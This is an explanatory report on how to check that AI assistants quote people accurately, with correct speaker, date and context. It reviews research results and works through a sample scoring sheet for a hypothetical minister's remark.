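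Gunjal and Durrett produced molecular facts in two steps. GPT-4 Turbo first identified the person or thing a claim was about, checked whether others shared the name, and chose a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession. It then took that detail from the original answer and added it to the claim. The researchers tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people with similar names, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley.

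| Method | Correct judgements | Unsupported claims caught | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| More restrictive prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Any added context helped, but the simple prompt did slightly better overall than the molecular method. The main evidence for molecular facts is a hand check of only 25 claims. In that check, 52% of the molecular facts were clear without being overloaded, compared with 16% for the simple prompt and 24% for the restrictive one. Even the molecular method missed about 61% of the unsupported claims, so it is far from a dependable test of who did what.

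Another experiment measured the harm from adding detail to claims. Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported a claim's main point, such as an album's release in 2018, but not a detail added in the rewrite, such as the album being a compilation. The checker then rejected the whole claim. They estimated that this would happen to between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the prompt. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so even the lower rate could affect some answers.

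The method assumes each claim has only one ambiguous name. It would not help distinguish between two remarks Varga made about the same trains in March and September.

### Checking the speaker

With a quotation record, a program can check the speaker by comparing names. The record for "balanced and fair" lists Svyrydenko, so the program rejects an answer that names Zelensky. Without a record, a model has to find the speaker in the article. It should answer the open question "Who said this?" before it sees the name in the draft. Asking "Did Zelensky say this?" is riskier because the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested often accepted false details in a question.

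The checker also has to separate speakers from the news organisations that quote them. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a claim that climate change had increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A check that accepted any name near the quotation could miss this error.

If a sentence combines several people's statements, each statement needs its own record. In an answer about Ukraine and NATO, Perplexity reported that Ukraine could not join during a war and that its possible membership had been a reason for the invasion. It did not explain that these positions came from opposing sides. Both sides' names might well appear in the source, so the checker would have to match each claim with the side that made it.

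### Checking the date

A report of speech involves at least three dates: when the person spoke, when the article appeared, and when the user asks. In 2025, Copilot confused the last two when it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a 2006 article. An assistant makes the same mistake if it writes in September that Varga "says" something she said in March.

A date check could follow these steps:

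1. Take the date of the remark from the record, and don't assume that it is the article's date.
2. Replace expressions such as "last week" with a calendar date, except inside a quotation.
3. Search for later statements by the same person on the same subject.
4. Open the cited article again and look for a correction.
5. If the person has since changed position, report both statements with their dates.

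A quotation stays accurate even if the speaker later changes their mind. If Varga praised the night trains in September, she would still have called them a poor use of public money in March. A publisher's correction, however, may mean that the speaker never said the words, as with Pierre Poilievre in *The New York Times*. An assistant that relies on a stored copy of an article can miss the correction.

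A search that finds no later statement is weak evidence that none exists. The answer should therefore give the date of the remark and use the past tense, so that it remains accurate even if the search missed a later statement.

### Checking the context with readers

The context check is the hardest to automate, because every sentence in a misleading excerpt may be accurate. One solution is to compare what readers would conclude from the excerpt and from the full passage. Someone who sees only Varga's criticism will probably think she wants to scrap the night trains, but in her full answer she promised to keep them if passengers returned. By contrast, leaving out a remark about the railway accounts would probably not change anyone's conclusion.

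Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, automated a similar comparison for news previews, the headlines and pictures that people see on social media. A model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the article. It labelled the preview misleading if the difference substantially changed the event's nature or implications.

The researchers used this method to build a set of 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. They kept a preview only if two models gave it the same label, and three human annotators largely agreed with the labels in the test set. About two-thirds of the misleading previews in the test set lacked background or conditions, much like a report that leaves out Varga's "if". Discarding the cases on which the models disagreed probably made the test easier than real news.

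Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, found that models are better at predicting a reader's conclusion than at explaining what makes a statement misleading. The study used 2,216 statements that fact-checkers had examined, about 44% of them from politicians or candidates. Each model received the claim, speaker, place, time, event, setting and a short description of the context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. The fields provided are close to those of a quotation record.

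All five models did well at predicting what readers would conclude. Their descriptions fully matched the reference in 84% to 97% of cases. Identifying the fault was much harder, as these F1 scores show:

| Fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker or source | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Real material in the wrong context | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Missing or selective information | 0.28 | 0.46 |

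The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prepare the evidence for the labels, which people then checked, and because the statements include claims about events as well as reports of speech. Even so, the scores suggest that a model needs both the source and a description of it. If a record names the wrong speaker, a model cannot detect the misattribution from that record alone, and a short summary of the context may omit the sentence that matters.

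Human readers would be a better test of an important quotation. An editor could show the excerpt to a few people who have not read the transcript and ask them what the minister intends to do. It is best to do this before publication, because McGlone's experiments suggest that restoring the full passage later does not fully correct a false impression.

### Training a model to notice what is missing

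Li and colleagues also used their previews to train a model. For each one, the model received the preview, the article and both descriptions of what a reader would understand. It then learned to produce an explanation and a verdict by reducing this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the explanation and verdict | all the material supplied and the tokens so far)

The training penalised the model for a wrong explanation or verdict, but not for describing a reader's impression in different words. This is sensible, because two people can describe the same impression differently.

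The original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, caught 42% of misleading previews. After training it caught 88%, more than the 76% caught by a related model with almost 30 times as many parameters. But the trained model also wrongly flagged 16% of the sound previews, up from 5%. A version trained only on the verdicts caught 75% of misleading previews, so training the model to explain the problem seems to have helped.

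Explanations also mattered for corrections. A model told only that a headline was misleading fixed it 17% of the time. The trained model found the problem, explained it and fixed the headline in 75% of cases, with a limit of three extra words. A quotation checker should therefore tell the writer which condition or date is missing, instead of just giving a low score.

The same idea could extend to speakers and dates. A developer could take a correct report of Varga's answer and make three faulty copies: one that credits the prime minister, one that moves the remark to September and one that omits her promise. Preference training, as in Quote-Tuning, could then teach a model to favour the correct version. Song and colleagues used a related technique for headlines, training a model to separate a quotation from others in the same article.

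A faulty copy that leaves out Varga's promise is shorter, so a model might learn only that longer answers are better. Adding harmless words to the faulty copy would remove that clue. Swapped names are also easier to produce than the errors assistants tend to make, such as gradually turning a senator's opinion into a fact. A model that does well on artificial examples might therefore still fail on real news.

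### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) warns against sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which social media might amplify. It classes this as an execution error, in which the model may understand the task but carry it out badly. Under the spec, models should try to reduce the harm by avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

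An invented insult from Varga would clearly fit the warning. The Zelensky quotation fits less well, since praise for a deal his own government made is unlikely to damage him. A company that focused on damaging errors could therefore overlook many ordinary misattributions.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant to quotations. For example, someone who asks why Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair" is relying on a false premise, and a good answer would point out that the words were Svyrydenko's. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another update on 29 October, with guidance on subjects including human intent, oversight and memory.

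These rules describe what OpenAI wants its models to do, and in 2025 the company acknowledged that its products did not yet fully follow them. Testing is needed to find out whether the models attribute words correctly.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose that in September a user asks what the transport minister thinks of the night trains. An assistant replies, 'Transport minister Ellen Varga thinks the night trains are "a poor use of public money",' and links to the committee's transcript. A scoring sheet based on the quotation record could use the four ratings from the EBU's study:

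| Check | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Words | No issues | They match the transcript |
| Speaker | No issues | Varga said them |
| Role | No issues | She was transport minister in March and still is |
| Date | Significant issues | "Thinks" presents a remark from March as her view in September |
| Occasion and question | Some issues | The answer mentions neither the hearing nor the accounts |
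| Context | Significant issues | Her promise to keep the trains is missing |
| Opinion | No issues | The answer presents the view as hers |
| Source | No issues | The link leads to the right passage |
| Later statements | Don't know | The scorer has not searched for any |

The answer has no issues on five of the nine checks, but it would still mislead the user about the minister's policy. Averaging the checks would hide this, so one significant issue should fail the answer. The "don't know" should remain until someone has searched for later statements.

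A better answer needs only one more clause and a date: 'On 4 March, Varga told a parliamentary committee that the night trains were "a poor use of public money", but promised to keep them if passengers returned that summer.' The assistant could then add anything she had said since.

### Who decides how much context is enough

Two careful scorers could still disagree about the context rating. The EBU asked its journalists whether a non-expert reader would get a complete answer that did not mislead. A definition in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) covers the omission of important facts that "a reasonable reader would need" to interpret an article's main claim fairly. A longer version also covers the omission of historical background and data collection methods. Under that version, a scorer might expect an answer about Varga to explain how the railway calculates the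 night trains' losses.

Even with a detailed definition, people disagree about whether a sentence can stand alone. Choi and colleagues' annotators had the same instructions, but their agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among the researchers was 0.51. When annotators edited a sentence, only about a third of their individual changes matched someone else's.

The speaker knows best what they meant by a remark, but may want to add excuses that were not part of it. A newspaper can judge what its readers already know, but may have chosen the excerpt because it was striking. AI companies want short answers that people like, and users cannot ask for a missing sentence if they don't know it exists.

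None of them should decide alone. It would be fairer to require, for every speaker, at least the name, the date, and any condition or qualification in the same answer that changes its meaning. Beyond that, an editor or evaluator with no stake in the remark could test the excerpt on ordinary readers. Varga should be able to point to a sentence the assistant left out, but the readers' conclusions should determine whether it is restored.
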